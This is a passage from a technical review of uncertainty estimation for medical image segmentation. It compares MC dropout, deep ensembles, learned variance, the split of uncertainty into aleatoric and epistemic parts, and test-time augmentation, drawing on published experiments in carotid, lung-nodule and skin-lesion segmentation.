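Two common choices for the last step are the variance of the probabilities, (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ(c) − p̄(c))², and the predictive entropy, −Σ p̄(c) log₂ p̄(c), summed over the classes. Base-2 logarithms give the entropy in bits, so with two classes it lies between 0 and 1. The base does not affect the ranking of pixels.

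Suppose five passes give a pixel lesion probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4. The mean is 0.62, so the pixel gets the label lesion, although two of the five probabilities are below 0.5. The variance is 0.054 and the predictive entropy is 0.96 bits, close to the maximum. A single pass with a probability of 0.8 would have an entropy of only 0.72 bits.

The formula for predictive entropy uses only the mean of the five passes, so the higher entropy does not come directly from their disagreement. If all five had given exactly 0.62, the entropy would still be 0.96 bits. In this form, MC dropout differs from softmax only in averaging over several passes.

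Averaging can still change the ranking. Suppose the first pixel has a plain softmax score of 0.8 and a second pixel gets 0.75 in every pass. Plain softmax puts the second pixel ahead in the queue for review. After averaging, the first pixel has a score of 0.62 and moves ahead of the second.

Variance across the dropout passes measures their disagreement, but it misses ambiguity on which they agree. If five passes each predict a probability of 0.5, the variance is zero, even though both labels are predicted to be equally likely. Mutual information, which is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single passes, also measures disagreement.

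Variance also depends on the mean. For an average probability p̄, it cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), so a pixel with an average of 0.98 has a variance of at most 0.02, less than half that of the example pixel. The softmax function compresses differences between large logits. If the logit difference alternates between 4 and 8, the probability moves only between 0.982 and 0.9997, and its variance is 0.00008. If the logit difference alternates between −1 and 1, the variance is 0.053. A confident error can therefore have a low variance even when its logits change a lot between passes.

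### Which summary of the passes finds errors

*A Quantitative Comparison of Epistemic Uncertainty Maps Applied to Multi-Class Segmentation* (Camarasa, Bos and colleagues, 2021) compared several ways to do the last step. It used MRI scans of the carotid artery in the neck from 145 patients at three Dutch hospitals. A 3D U-Net segmented the scans into the artery's wall, its interior (the lumen) and the background.

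The experiment used 144 versions of the network, one for each combination of eight training-set sizes, nine dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.9 and two types of random noise. One type set features to zero, and the other multiplied them by random numbers with the same mean and variance as the first type. Each network made 50 passes over the scans of 52 test patients. The score for each uncertainty map was the area under the precision-recall curve for finding mislabelled voxels.

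Predictive entropy and mutual information did best. The table gives a 95% credible interval for the share of networks in which predictive entropy beat each alternative. Under the statistical model, each interval has a 95% probability of containing the true share.

| Alternative to predictive entropy | Share of networks in which predictive entropy did better |
|---|---|
| Mutual information | 49–65% |
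| Variance, averaged over the classes | 63–78% |
| Entropy of the spread of sampled probabilities, averaged over the classes | 65–80% |
| Overlap between the two likeliest classes (Bhattacharyya coefficient) | 93–99% |
| Overlap between the two likeliest classes (KL divergence) | 95–100% |

The interval for mutual information includes 50%, so the study does not show a difference between it and predictive entropy. The overlap scores compare the sampled probabilities of the two most likely classes, on the assumption that the choice between them is uncertain when their samples are similar. The version that uses KL divergence did poorly because it tended to mark large regions as equally uncertain.

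The table shows the number of wins but not their size. The intervals are probably too narrow because they were calculated as if the 144 networks were independent, although all of them used the same test patients and overlapping training data. Camarasa and colleagues repeated the comparison patient by patient with only the ten most accurate networks and reached similar conclusions about the best and worst scores.

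Predictive entropy, which depends only on the mean of the dropout passes, did at least as well as scores that measure the spread between them. This weakens the case that disagreement reveals errors. A likely reason is that many errors lie along edges where the passes agree that the probability is near 0.5, so variance misses them. Camarasa and colleagues did not include the softmax score from an ordinary single pass, so their results don't show how much the averaging helped.

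They also tested separate maps for each class, and the ranking of these maps reversed with the choice of evaluation measure. In 89–97% of networks, the predictive entropy of "wall or not wall" gave a higher precision-recall area for the vessel wall than the variance did. But this entropy did worst on the BraTS uncertainty challenge's measure, which removes voxels above each uncertainty threshold and penalises the removal of correct ones. The precision-recall area depends only on the order of the voxels by uncertainty. The BraTS measure also depends on the size of the uncertainty values, and the map with the lowest values overall did best on it.

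### Dropout rate, placement and number of passes

At a dropout rate of zero, every pass is identical, so the variance is zero everywhere. At a very high rate, the passes differ but the masks become poor. In Camarasa and colleagues' experiments, high rates reduced the Dice score, and three networks with a rate of 0.9 and only three or five training images failed to train. The most accurate network used a rate of 0.3 and all 69 training patients, and reached a Dice score of 0.89 for the lumen and 0.76 for the wall.

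The evidence is mixed on how much the dropout rate affects the final uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani found that tanh networks with rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had almost the same uncertainty after full training. In the engineering tutorial, MC dropout was unstable when the rate, the length of training or the size of the network changed. Gal and Ghahramani's result comes from a curve of about 200 points, so it is a weak basis for choosing the rate in a medical network without testing it.

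Dropout rates vary widely in practice. In *A Dataset of Laryngeal Endoscopic Images with Comparative Study*, Laves, Bicker and colleagues (2018) segmented images of the vocal folds and mapped the variance of each class probability. Their SegNet used a dropout rate of 0.5 after every pooling and upsampling step, while their ENet used 0.01 in its first stage and 0.1 afterwards. With the weights held fixed, the factor p/(1 − p) in the variance formula, where p is the dropout rate, is about 0.01 at a rate of 0.01 and 1 at a rate of 0.5. A warning threshold chosen for one network may therefore not suit another.

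*Concrete Dropout*, by Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), offers a way to learn the rate of each layer during training. Ordinary masks consist of zeros and ones, which give gradient descent no slope to follow when it adjusts p. Concrete dropout replaces them with

z = sigmoid( [log p − log(1 − p) + log u − log(1 − u)] / t ),

where u is a random number between 0 and 1, the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and t is a small constant. The software multiplies the feature by 1 − z. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.1, a draw of u = 0.5 gives a z of almost exactly 0 and keeps the feature, whereas u = 0.9 gives 0.9997 and removes it. The formula is smooth in p, so training can adjust the rate along with the weights.

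The training objective includes a term that pushes each dropout rate towards 0.5, and the term's influence falls as the number of training examples grows. On artificial data, the learned rates were near 0.5 in every layer with ten examples and between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000. This partly answers Osband and colleagues, because the rate now depends on the amount of data. They accept that learning the rate improves the approximation, but note that it doesn't guarantee how quickly or how closely the result approaches exact inference.

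Gal and colleagues also tested the method on segmentation of street scenes:

| Network | Jaccard without sampling | Jaccard with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 65.8% | – |
| Hand-tuned rate of 0.2 | 67.1% | 67.2% |
| Concrete dropout | 67.2% | 67.4% |

Training with dropout added 1.3 points or more, while sampling at test time added only 0.1 or 0.2. Concrete dropout also improved calibration. Its main practical benefit is that it replaces a search over dropout rates, which requires a full training run for each candidate.

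The learned rates are also relevant to where to put dropout. An earlier manual search with SegNet favoured dropout in the middle layers, which hold the most weights. In a different network, concrete dropout learned nearly the opposite, with higher rates in the second and last layers and almost no dropout in the first and middle ones. Neither pattern matches the uniform dropout that people often use. The theory starts with dropout before every layer, and both patterns differ from that only in their rates, since a rate near zero amounts to no dropout.

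More passes reduce the random error in the average, but halving it takes four times as many. If the variance between passes is 0.054, the standard error of the mean over T passes is √(0.054/T), which is 0.10 for five passes, 0.03 for 50 and 0.007 for 1,000. In the worked example, a different draw of five masks could easily have moved the mean below 0.5 and changed the label. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but considered ten enough for a reasonable estimate.

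### Adding dropout to a trained network

The Bayesian argument for Monte Carlo dropout applies to networks trained with dropout. Many good medical networks were trained without it, and retraining them takes time, so some researchers add dropout only at test time. Because the weights were not trained with missing features, the forward passes with dropout can produce worse segmentations than the original network.

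In *Enhancing Uncertainty Estimation in Semantic Segmentation via Monte-Carlo Frequency Dropout*, Zeevi, Staib and Onofrey (2025) applied Monte Carlo dropout to existing nnU-Net models for the prostate and liver, and to MedSAM, a general medical segmentation model, for lungs on chest X-rays. They argue that removing single positions from a feature map creates false edges and breaks real ones. Their alternative, frequency dropout, applies a Fourier transform to the feature map, deletes random frequencies and transforms the result back. Each deletion slightly changes the texture of the whole map instead of leaving isolated holes.

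In one study, researchers made 30 passes each with ordinary dropout and frequency dropout, and used the standard deviation of the probabilities as the uncertainty. They compared this uncertainty with the errors of the original network without dropout, so a hospital could keep its existing masks and use the passes only for warnings. The best version of frequency dropout had better-calibrated uncertainty than the best version of ordinary dropout.

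Adding dropout to a network after training can make its segmentations less accurate. For liver tumours, averaging 30 passes with ordinary dropout lowered the Dice by 11.7% from the original network's 0.606, whereas frequency dropout raised it by 3.5%. For the other structures, neither method changed the Dice by more than about 1%.

The best settings varied between organs, with higher dropout rates working better for the liver and lower rates for the lungs. Ordinary dropout tended to work better in the contracting half of the network or throughout it, while frequency dropout tended to work better in the expanding half. Zeevi and colleagues tried six rates and three placements for each method but don't describe using separate patients to choose among them, so the best results they report may be optimistic. They measured calibration, which doesn't show that errors get higher uncertainty than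 correct predictions. Their ordinary dropout removed single positions in the feature maps, whereas Camarasa and colleagues removed whole maps, which leaves the structure within the remaining maps intact. The comparison therefore doesn't show that frequency dropout would beat dropout of whole maps.

*Rate-In* (2024) adjusts the dropout rates at test time according to how much information each layer loses. On artificial data, its uncertainty intervals were narrower and more stable than those from a constant rate of 0.10.

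### Deep ensembles

The more direct way to sample different networks is to train several. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) recommend five networks as a default. Each starts from different random weights and trains on the whole training set in a different order. At test time the software averages their probabilities and can compute variance or entropy as it does with dropout.

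Starting each network in an ensemble from different random weights provides enough variety. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried training each network on its own random sample of the data, drawn with replacement, but performance fell. Each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples, which is a considerable loss when labelled scans are scarce.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues describe MC dropout as an ensemble whose members share their weights, and find this more plausible than the Bayesian interpretation when nobody has tuned the dropout rate to the data. Sharing weights means that only one network has to be trained, but it also makes the members similar. Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, found that networks with different random starts reach different solutions, while networks sampled around a single training run make similar predictions even when their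 weights differ a lot. If all the dropout passes come from one solution, they may repeat the same confident mistake, whereas a separately trained network is more likely to disagree. In Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiments, ensembles of separately trained networks matched or outperformed MC dropout.

Ensembles cost more to train but can be cheaper to run:

| Method | Training runs | Networks to store | Passes per image |
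|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| MC dropout with 30 passes | 1 | 1 | 30 |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | 5 | 5 |

For example, if training takes 48 hours and one pass over a scan takes two seconds, the four extra training runs take 192 hours. The ensemble saves 25 passes, or 50 seconds, on every scan, so it makes up for the extra training time after about 14,000 scans. A hospital with a few hundred scans a year would use less computation with MC dropout, while a large screening programme might use less with the ensemble.

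MC dropout can be made faster at test time. If dropout is present only in the later layers, the earlier layers produce the same features in every pass, so the software needs to compute them only once. The passes can also run in parallel, as Gal and Ghahramani point out, which reduces the running time but not the total computation.

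## The case for measuring data noise and model uncertainty together

A high uncertainty score from softmax or MC dropout shows that a pixel's label is doubtful but not why, and the best response can depend on the cause. More training images would not resolve where a blurred edge ends, but they might teach the network to label a kind of lesion it has not seen before.

Supporters of a joint approach want to estimate aleatoric uncertainty for blurred edges, epistemic uncertainty for unfamiliar lesions, and total uncertainty for deciding which pixels to check. *CUPID* (Xu and Fan, 2026) describes how a clinic could use the distinction when screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. High aleatoric uncertainty may point to a blurred or noisy photograph, which the clinic can retake. High epistemic uncertainty may point to signs of disease that were rare in the model's training data, which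 call for expert review and perhaps further training of the model.

The joint approach should also find errors that a single estimate would miss, because the total uncertainty is meant to be high both where the dropout passes produce different predictions and where they consistently indicate an ambiguous label.

### A network with two outputs

Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, proposed the best-known version. Their network has a second output that estimates the noise at each pixel. The idea is easiest to follow when the network predicts a number, such as the distance from the camera. It then outputs a prediction ŷ and a variance σ², and training minimises

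(y − ŷ)² / 2σ² + ½ ln σ²,

where y is the true value. A large variance shrinks the first term, so it pays where the prediction is far off. The second term grows with the variance, which stops the network from treating every pixel as noisy. If the prediction is off by 3, raising the variance from 1 to 9 cuts the loss from 4.5 to 1.6. If it is off by 0.5, the same change raises the loss from 0.13 to 1.11.

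For a given error, the loss is smallest when σ² equals the squared error. Nobody has to label the noise, because the network learns which kinds of pixel tend to have large errors. Those pixels also count for less in training, which makes the network less sensitive to wrong labels.

In segmentation the label is a class, so there is no numerical error to compare with the variance. Kendall and Gal put the noise on the logits instead:

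1. For each class k at a pixel, the network outputs a logit aₖ and a standard deviation σₖ.
2. The software draws a random number εₖ for each class from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and forms the noisy logits aₖ + σₖεₖ.
3. It repeats the draw several times, applies the softmax function to each set of noisy logits and averages the probabilities.
4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the average probability of the reference class.

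Each class needs its own random number, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The sampling takes little computation because it repeats only the last step of the network.

Suppose a network with two classes gets a pixel wrong by a logit difference of 3. Without noise, the correct class has a probability of 0.05 and the loss is 3.05. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 3 to the difference makes some samples favor the correct class, which raises its average probability to 0.19 and lowers the loss to 1.64. On a pixel that the network gets right by the same margin, the noise raises the loss from 0.05 to 0.22. With the logits fixed, this much noise lowers the average loss if the network gets more than about 11% of pixels with this margin wrong.

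A network like this has only one set of weights, so it still can't estimate epistemic uncertainty. Kendall and Gal estimate it by leaving dropout on at test time, so that each pass produces its own logits and variances. With 20 dropout masks and ten noise samples per mask, the software runs the network 20 times and calculates 200 softmaxes at each pixel.

Nearly all the extra time needed to measure both comes from dropout. Kendall and Gal's network took 150 milliseconds for a 640 × 480 pixel image, and the learned variance added negligible time. Fifty dropout passes often made prediction 50 times slower, which would mean 7.5 seconds per image.

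### Splitting the total

Let pₜ be the class probabilities from dropout pass t, already averaged over the noise samples if the network has a variance output, and let p̄ be their average over the T passes. If H stands for entropy, then

H(p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ H(pₜ) + mutual information.

Predictive entropy measures total uncertainty and is the sum of two parts. The aleatoric part is the average entropy of the individual passes, because this uncertainty remains after the weights are fixed. The epistemic part is the mutual information, which comes from not knowing which weights are right.

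Two pixels with the same average probability show the difference:

| | Pixel A: every pass gives 0.5 | Pixel B: half the passes give 0.95 and half 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Average entropy of the passes | 1 bit | 0.29 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |

Pixel A resembles the blurred edge, where all the sampled networks agree that the label could go either way. At pixel B, each network is confident, but half of them disagree with the other half. Both labels are equally likely at each pixel, so predictive entropy ranks the two pixels first for review. Mutual information would miss pixel A. Average entropy would rank pixel B below a pixel where every pass gives a probability of 0.9, which has an entropy of 0.47 bits.

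Most pixels have both data noise and model uncertainty. The earlier example, with passes of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.4, has a predictive entropy of 0.96 bits, the sum of 0.79 bits of average entropy and 0.17 bits of mutual information. By this measure, less than a fifth of the uncertainty is epistemic, even though two of the five passes give a different label from the final one.

Kwon and colleagues later split the variance of the label in a similar way. *Artificial Intellgence* (2021), a collection of symposium papers, restates their formula for any number of classes. For two classes, with p now standing for the probability of lesion, it becomes

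p̄(1 − p̄) = (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(1 − pₜ) + (1/T) Σₜ (pₜ − p̄)².

The first term on the right is aleatoric, and the second, the variance across passes, is epistemic. Multiplying out the right side confirms the formula, because the average of pₜ² cancels. The terms are 0.25 and 0 for pixel A, and 0.0475 and 0.2025 for pixel B, so both pixels again have the same total of 0.25.

Neither formula needs the learned variance, so both work with the probabilities from ordinary MC dropout or a deep ensemble. The total is then the predictive entropy that MC dropout already provides. With two classes, p̄(1 − p̄) ranks pixels in the same order as this entropy. The split may help someone decide what to do about a doubtful pixel, but it does not change which pixels have the highest total. A network with a variance output can find errors better than MC dropout only if the noisy-logit loss leads to better probabilities.

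### What learned variance leaves out

Some studies use the learned variance alone as the uncertainty score. Jungo and Reyes did this, using the logits only to predict the class, and the score had by far the lowest overlap with the errors on both ISIC and BraTS. Unlike the total described above, this score omits how close the logits are to the decision boundary.

Suppose a pixel on the edge of a lesion has a logit difference of 0.1 with a noise variance of 0.2, and a pixel well inside the lesion has a difference of 8 with a variance of 2. The inner pixel has ten times the learned variance, but its logit difference is so far from zero that the noise hardly affects the prediction. After averaging over the noise, the inner pixel has a lesion probability of 0.999 and an entropy of 0.01 bits, while the edge pixel has a probability of 0.52 and an entropy of almost 1 bit. The inner pixel is therefore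 more uncertain by learned variance but less uncertain by predictive entropy.

Another problem is that, with two classes, the training loss at a pixel depends only on the average probability, and different combinations of logits and noise can produce the same average. For example, a logit difference of 3 with noise of standard deviation 3 gives an average probability of 0.81, and so does a difference of 1.42 with no noise. The loss is the same in both cases, whichever label the pixel has, although the learned variance is 9 in the first and 0 in the second.

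When the logit difference is zero, the average probability is 0.5 for any amount of noise, because the noise pushes the difference up as often as down. Predicting a large variance therefore does not reduce the loss at the pixels where the network is most likely to be wrong. With only a few draws, noise slightly raises the expected loss, because the average varies around 0.5 and the logarithmic loss rises more for low averages than it falls for high ones.

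In practice a network does not fit each pixel separately, and its variance output can still follow visible features. Kendall and Gal found higher aleatoric uncertainty at object boundaries and on objects far from the camera. But in one of their street scenes, the network failed to segment the footpath, and only the epistemic uncertainty rose there.

DeVries and Taylor (2018) found something similar with skin lesions in *Leveraging Uncertainty Estimates for Predicting Segmentation Quality*. They trained U-Nets on the ISIC 2017 images, using 100 noise samples for the version with learned variance. When the predicted mask was close to the reference, all the methods produced similar uncertainty maps, with a tight ring along the border. When the mask was very poor, maximum softmax probability and MC dropout generally gave high uncertainty in the mislabelled regions. The learned variance usually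 produced only a narrow band of low uncertainty around the predicted lesion and did not mark other areas that might be wrong. DeVries and Taylor judged this by eye from example images, but one would expect it from a score that follows visible edges.

### Whether the split works on real images

Kendall and Gal tested their approach on CamVid, a set of street scenes with 11 classes and 367 training images. The average Jaccard was 67.1% for the ordinary network, 67.4% with learned variance, 67.2% with MC dropout and 67.5% with both. On NYUv2, a harder set of indoor scenes with 40 classes, using both raised the average Jaccard from 36.5% to 37.3%.

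Kendall and Gal also removed the most uncertain pixels step by step and measured the precision of the rest. The precision curves for a network with only learned variance and one with only MC dropout were very similar. They suggest that when a network models only one kind of uncertainty, that estimate partly makes up for the missing one. If so, measuring both may do little to help find errors.

To see whether the estimates behave as the theory predicts, they trained on a quarter, half or all of CamVid and also tested the networks on the unfamiliar indoor scenes:

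| Training images | Test images | Aleatoric entropy | Epistemic variance of the logits (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 0.156 | 1.66 |
| All of CamVid | CamVid | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | NYUv2 | 0.264 | 11.8 |

The epistemic estimate fell as the training set grew, while the aleatoric estimate showed no steady trend. Both results fit the theory, and they are the main reason to expect epistemic uncertainty to matter more when labelled images are scarce. Extra street scenes did not lower the epistemic estimate for indoor scenes, which is reasonable because street scenes contain little information about rooms.

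Kendall and Gal conclude that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on unfamiliar images. Their results for predicting distance support this, but their aleatoric entropy results do not. With all the training images, this entropy rose from 0.111 on street scenes to 0.264 indoors. The epistemic estimate rose almost ninefold, so the two estimates do differ, but a high aleatoric score alone does not show whether an image is noisy or unfamiliar.

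In *VALUES*, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) object that Kendall and Gal compared average uncertainty scores between datasets without measuring how well the scores separate individual images. To test whether aleatoric uncertainty is high where experts disagree about the label, they correlate the uncertainty map with a map of the disagreement. They use AUROC to test whether epistemic uncertainty is higher on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones.

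They ran the test on three kinds of data:

- The simulated data consist of 3D spheres with blurred borders. Three artificial raters draw the border at different distances, and the smallest of their masks is a tenth of the size of the largest. The unfamiliar images contain cubes, or spheres with a new brightness or position.
- The medical data are CT scans of 901 lung nodules, each outlined by four experts. In one version the unfamiliar nodules have a different texture from those used in training, and in another they are malignant instead of benign.
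- The street scenes come from a computer game, with real photographs as the unfamiliar images. Kahl and colleagues created ambiguity by randomly switching the labels of five classes, such as cars and pedestrians, a third of the time.

The results for an ensemble of five networks were:

| Test | Average entropy (aleatoric) | Mutual information (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|
| *Correlation with disagreement* | | |
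| Spheres | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Lung nodules, texture version | 0.49 | 0.39 |
| Street scenes | 0.27 | −0.23 |
| *AUROC for unfamiliar images* | | |
| Spheres | 0.44 | 0.85 |
| Lung nodules, new texture | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Lung nodules, malignant | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street scenes | 0.67 | 0.90 |

On the spheres, each measure captures the kind of uncertainty it is meant to capture and captures the other kind poorly. On the nodules, however, mutual information follows the experts' disagreement almost as well as average entropy does. Experts mostly disagree along a nodule's border, and the networks in an ensemble differ there too, so both maps highlight the same thin band. Skin lesions and gliomas also have uncertain borders, so the two maps are likely to overlap for them too.

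The AUROCs also depend on how the pixel scores are combined into one score per image. The table uses the most uncertain small patch for spheres and nodules, and the sum over the image for street scenes. If the score for malignant nodules is instead the average over the pixels above a threshold, mutual information has an AUROC of 0.75 and average entropy 0.53, both lower than with patches.

When neither the training nor the test images of spheres had blurred borders, average entropy detected unfamiliar objects about as well as mutual information (0.94 against 0.95). So average entropy, which is supposed to measure aleatoric uncertainty, also responds to unfamiliar objects. Separating the two kinds of uncertainty helped most when blur made the familiar images ambiguous, because their high average entropy then hid the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images.

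Poor modelling of noise may explain part of these networks' trouble on real images. Kendall and Gal's method draws the noise at each pixel independently, so a sample looks like a mask with random speckles. Stochastic segmentation networks, which Kahl and colleagues also tested, learn noise that is correlated between pixels and can move a whole stretch of border or relabel a whole object. In the street scenes, the aleatoric measure from these stochastic networks had a correlation of 0.70 with the switched labels. On the nodules, however, the measure meant to be epistemic correlated slightly better with the experts' disagreement than the aleatoric one did (0.64 against 0.59).

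The score from a single softmax pass had a surprisingly high correlation of 0.51 on the street scenes. This fits the earlier point that cross-entropy training pushes each label's probability towards the share of annotators who would choose it. On the nodules, the score's correlation was only 0.32, lower than that of the ensemble's average entropy.

In *Laplacian Segmentation Networks Improve Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Zepf, Wanna and colleagues (2023) try to improve the epistemic estimate by placing a normal distribution around a trained network's weights. The distribution is wide in directions where changing the weights barely affects the loss and narrow where a small change raises it quickly. Sampling from it gives alternative networks without training them or removing features at random.

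Zepf and colleagues combined three ways of modelling aleatoric uncertainty (an ordinary U-Net and two stochastic segmentation networks) with three ways of modelling epistemic uncertainty (an ensemble, MC dropout and their own method). The test images were skin lesions from ISIC 2019, brain tumours from BraTS and MRI scans of the prostate. For ISIC, the unfamiliar images included healthy skin and smartphone photographs of lesions. They made the unfamiliar MRI scans by adding artefacts such as blur and ghosting to ordinary ones.

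The new method detected unfamiliar images best on average across the three datasets, although MC dropout did better on BraTS. But aleatoric and epistemic measures had similar AUROCs across all the combinations, which Zepf and colleagues take as a sign that the two remain strongly correlated. This evidence is indirect, because two scores can have the same AUROC and still rank the images differently. However, it agrees with the results on lung nodules, and it comes from the kinds of image that most studies of error detection use.

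Zepf and colleagues also found that two other epistemic measures separated familiar from unfamiliar images better than mutual information did. One was the variance of the probabilities across sampled networks, and the other measured how much pairs of networks differ. A weak separation can therefore come from the choice of measure as well as from the network.

### Test-time augmentation

Test-time augmentation produces several predictions by changing the image instead of the weights. The software segments flipped, rotated or slightly noisy copies of the image, then reverses any flip or rotation so that the pixels line up again. It computes the average, entropy and mutual information with the same formulas as for dropout passes. Kahl and colleagues made 16 copies of each 3D scan by applying each of the eight combinations of flips with and without added noise.

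Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty test-time augmentation measures. Ayhan and Berens (2018) and Wang and colleagues (2019) describe it as aleatoric, on the intuition that altering the image imitates variation in how a scanner or camera might have recorded the same patient. Hu and colleagues (2019) describe it as epistemic. According to Kahl and colleagues, neither side had tested its claim.

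Disagreement between a network's predictions for altered copies of an image can be read as epistemic uncertainty. Training usually includes flipped and noisy copies of the images, so a perfectly trained network gives every copy of a training image the same prediction, and the mutual information between prediction and alteration is zero. If the copies of a new image get different predictions, adding that image to the training set and retraining would remove the disagreement. Uncertainty that more data can remove is epistemic by definition. Uncertainty that is the same in every copy stays in the average entropy, which remains the aleatoric part.

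The experiments support this. In the street scenes, mutual information from test-time augmentation detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.90 for the ensemble and 0.51 for MC dropout. On the nodules with a new texture, its AUROC was 0.59, below the ensemble's 0.65.

The argument depends on using the same alterations in training and testing. If the software blurs an image at test time and the network has never seen blurred images, the predictions may change simply because the blur is unfamiliar. A strong blur also removes information about the edge that no amount of training data can restore.

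Joy, Sedai and Garnavi (2021), in *Analyzing Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty for Drusen Segmentation*, followed Ayhan and Berens. Drusen are deposits under the retina that can be an early sign of macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in old age. The study treated the uncertainty from ten passes of MC dropout as epistemic and the uncertainty from test-time augmentation as aleatoric. The test-time augmentations were brightness and contrast changes, blurring and rotation. Of these, only rotation was also used to extend the training set, so Kahl and colleagues' argument applies only in part.

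The dropout and augmentation scores were both predictive entropies, which measure total uncertainty whether it comes from the weights or the image, so their similar results are not surprising. Leaving out the most uncertain 2–3% of pixels raised the average Dice on large drusen to 0.80 with either score, from 0.72 with dropout and 0.73 with augmentation. On small drusen, both ended at 0.57. The excluded pixels contained many errors, but the experiment cannot show that one score measured noise and the other measured gaps in the model's knowledge.

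### Which part finds the errors

A pixel can be wrong because the image is ambiguous or because the network has learned too little, so in theory total uncertainty, which covers both causes, should be best for finding errors. Kahl and colleagues' results partly support this. Total uncertainty was consistently best for calibrated confidence at single pixels. For finding poorly segmented images among those similar to the training data, it was always better than the average of the measures tested. But the epistemic part alone did better than the total on the nodules, and the aleatoric part alone did better on the street scenes, where the switched labels caused many of the failures.

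Xu and Fan found the same kind of reversal in medical image classification. They attach a small module to a trained classifier and leave the classifier unchanged. One branch of the module learns a variance, and the other alters the classifier's internal features as much as it can while keeping the prediction the same on the training images. The epistemic score for a new image is the size of the change that a similar alteration causes in its prediction.

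They tested how well each score separates wrong from correct diagnoses:

| Score | AUROC, glaucoma | AUROC, skin lesions (HAM10000) |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and Fan, aleatoric | 0.870 | 0.769 |
| Xu and Fan, epistemic | 0.769 | 0.855 |
| MC dropout | 0.768 | 0.829 |

The aleatoric score was better for glaucoma and the epistemic score for skin lesions. Xu and Fan infer that uncertainty comes mainly from noise in the glaucoma images and from the model's limited knowledge in the more varied skin images. They base this on the scores alone, and nothing else in the comparison shows that the glaucoma images are noisier. The aleatoric score was also better than the epistemic score at detecting everyday photographs given to a glaucoma classifier (0.983 against 0.898), even though the epistemic score is the one meant to detect unfamiliar images.

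The learned variance that worked well for glaucoma was trained with a different loss from the one that performed poorly in segmentation. Xu and Fan apply the formula for numerical predictions to the difference between the class probabilities and the label. That loss is smallest when the variance equals the expected squared error, so the variance branch learns directly where the classifier tends to be wrong. The noisy-logit loss used in segmentation does not directly train the variance to match the squared error.

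Their main comparison reports the two scores separately, so it does not show whether a combined score would have matched the better one on both datasets. It also evaluates one diagnosis per image, whereas a segmentation network makes thousands of predictions per image, and many of its errors fall along a border, where both kinds of uncertainty tend to be high.

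## Which score finds errors in skin-lesion segmentation

Two early studies compared softmax, MC dropout and learned variance on the same skin images. DeVries and Taylor (2018) tried to find whole masks that had failed, and Jungo and Reyes (2019) tried to find wrong pixels. Newer networks outperform the U-Nets used in both studies, but several later studies leave out the plain softmax score, so these two are still the main evidence on whether the other methods beat it.

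### Predicting which masks fail

Even a good mask has uncertain pixels, usually in a ring along the border, so total uncertainty is a poor guide to failure. DeVries and Taylor therefore trained a second network to predict the mask's Jaccard index from the image, the predicted mask and the uncertainty map. They counted a Jaccard index below 0.7 as a failure and tested the method on the 600 test images of ISIC 2017.

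The test included a fourth method, learned confidence, in which the segmentation network has an extra output c between 0 and 1. During training, the software mixes the correct label into the prediction:

mixed probability = c · softmax probability + (1 − c) · correct label.

A penalty, such as −ln c, discourages low values of c. If the correct class has a softmax probability of 0.2, lowering c from 1 to 0.5 raises the mixed probability to 0.6 and, with this penalty, cuts the total loss from 1.61 to 1.20. If the correct class already has a probability of 0.95, the same change raises the total loss from 0.05 to 0.72. The loss is therefore lowest when c is high except where the network is likely to be wrong.

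DeVries and Taylor trained five segmentation networks for each method. The table gives the average and spread over the five runs:

| Input to the second network | Error in predicted Jaccard (RMSE) | AUROC for failures | Precision-recall area for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image and mask only | 0.198 ± 0.011 | 0.798 ± 0.038 | 0.664 ± 0.079 |
| With softmax map | 0.168 ± 0.014 | 0.884 ± 0.022 | 0.805 ± 0.032 |
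| With MC dropout map | 0.163 ± 0.010 | 0.881 ± 0.008 | 0.781 ± 0.030 |
| With learned variance map | 0.196 ± 0.023 | 0.855 ± 0.015 | 0.762 ± 0.045 |
| With learned confidence map | 0.167 ± 0.019 | 0.883 ± 0.014 | 0.791 ± 0.039 |

Adding the softmax map raised the AUROC by 0.086. If the spreads are standard deviations, that increase is more than four times the standard error of the difference, so having a map clearly helps. Softmax and MC dropout differed by 0.003, which is less than either spread, so the 20 dropout passes brought no measurable gain.

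The evidence against learned variance is weaker. Its AUROC was 0.029 lower than softmax's, or about 2.4 standard errors, and its precision-recall area was within noise of MC dropout's. Using its map improved the AUROC compared with using no map, but hardly changed the error in the predicted Jaccard.

All five runs used the same 600 test images, so the spreads don't show how much the results would change with a different 600. Each segmentation network also made its own masks, so the methods had slightly different failures to find, though the average Jaccard was similar throughout, at 0.73 ± 0.02.

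Two older ways of predicting segmentation quality did worse than the softmax map. QualityNet, which predicts quality from the image with everything outside the mask removed, had an AUROC of 0.809. Reverse classification accuracy, which trains a new model on the predicted mask and tests it on images with known masks, had an AUROC of 0.537, probably because it was designed for scans in which organs have similar shapes and positions, whereas skin lesions vary widely.

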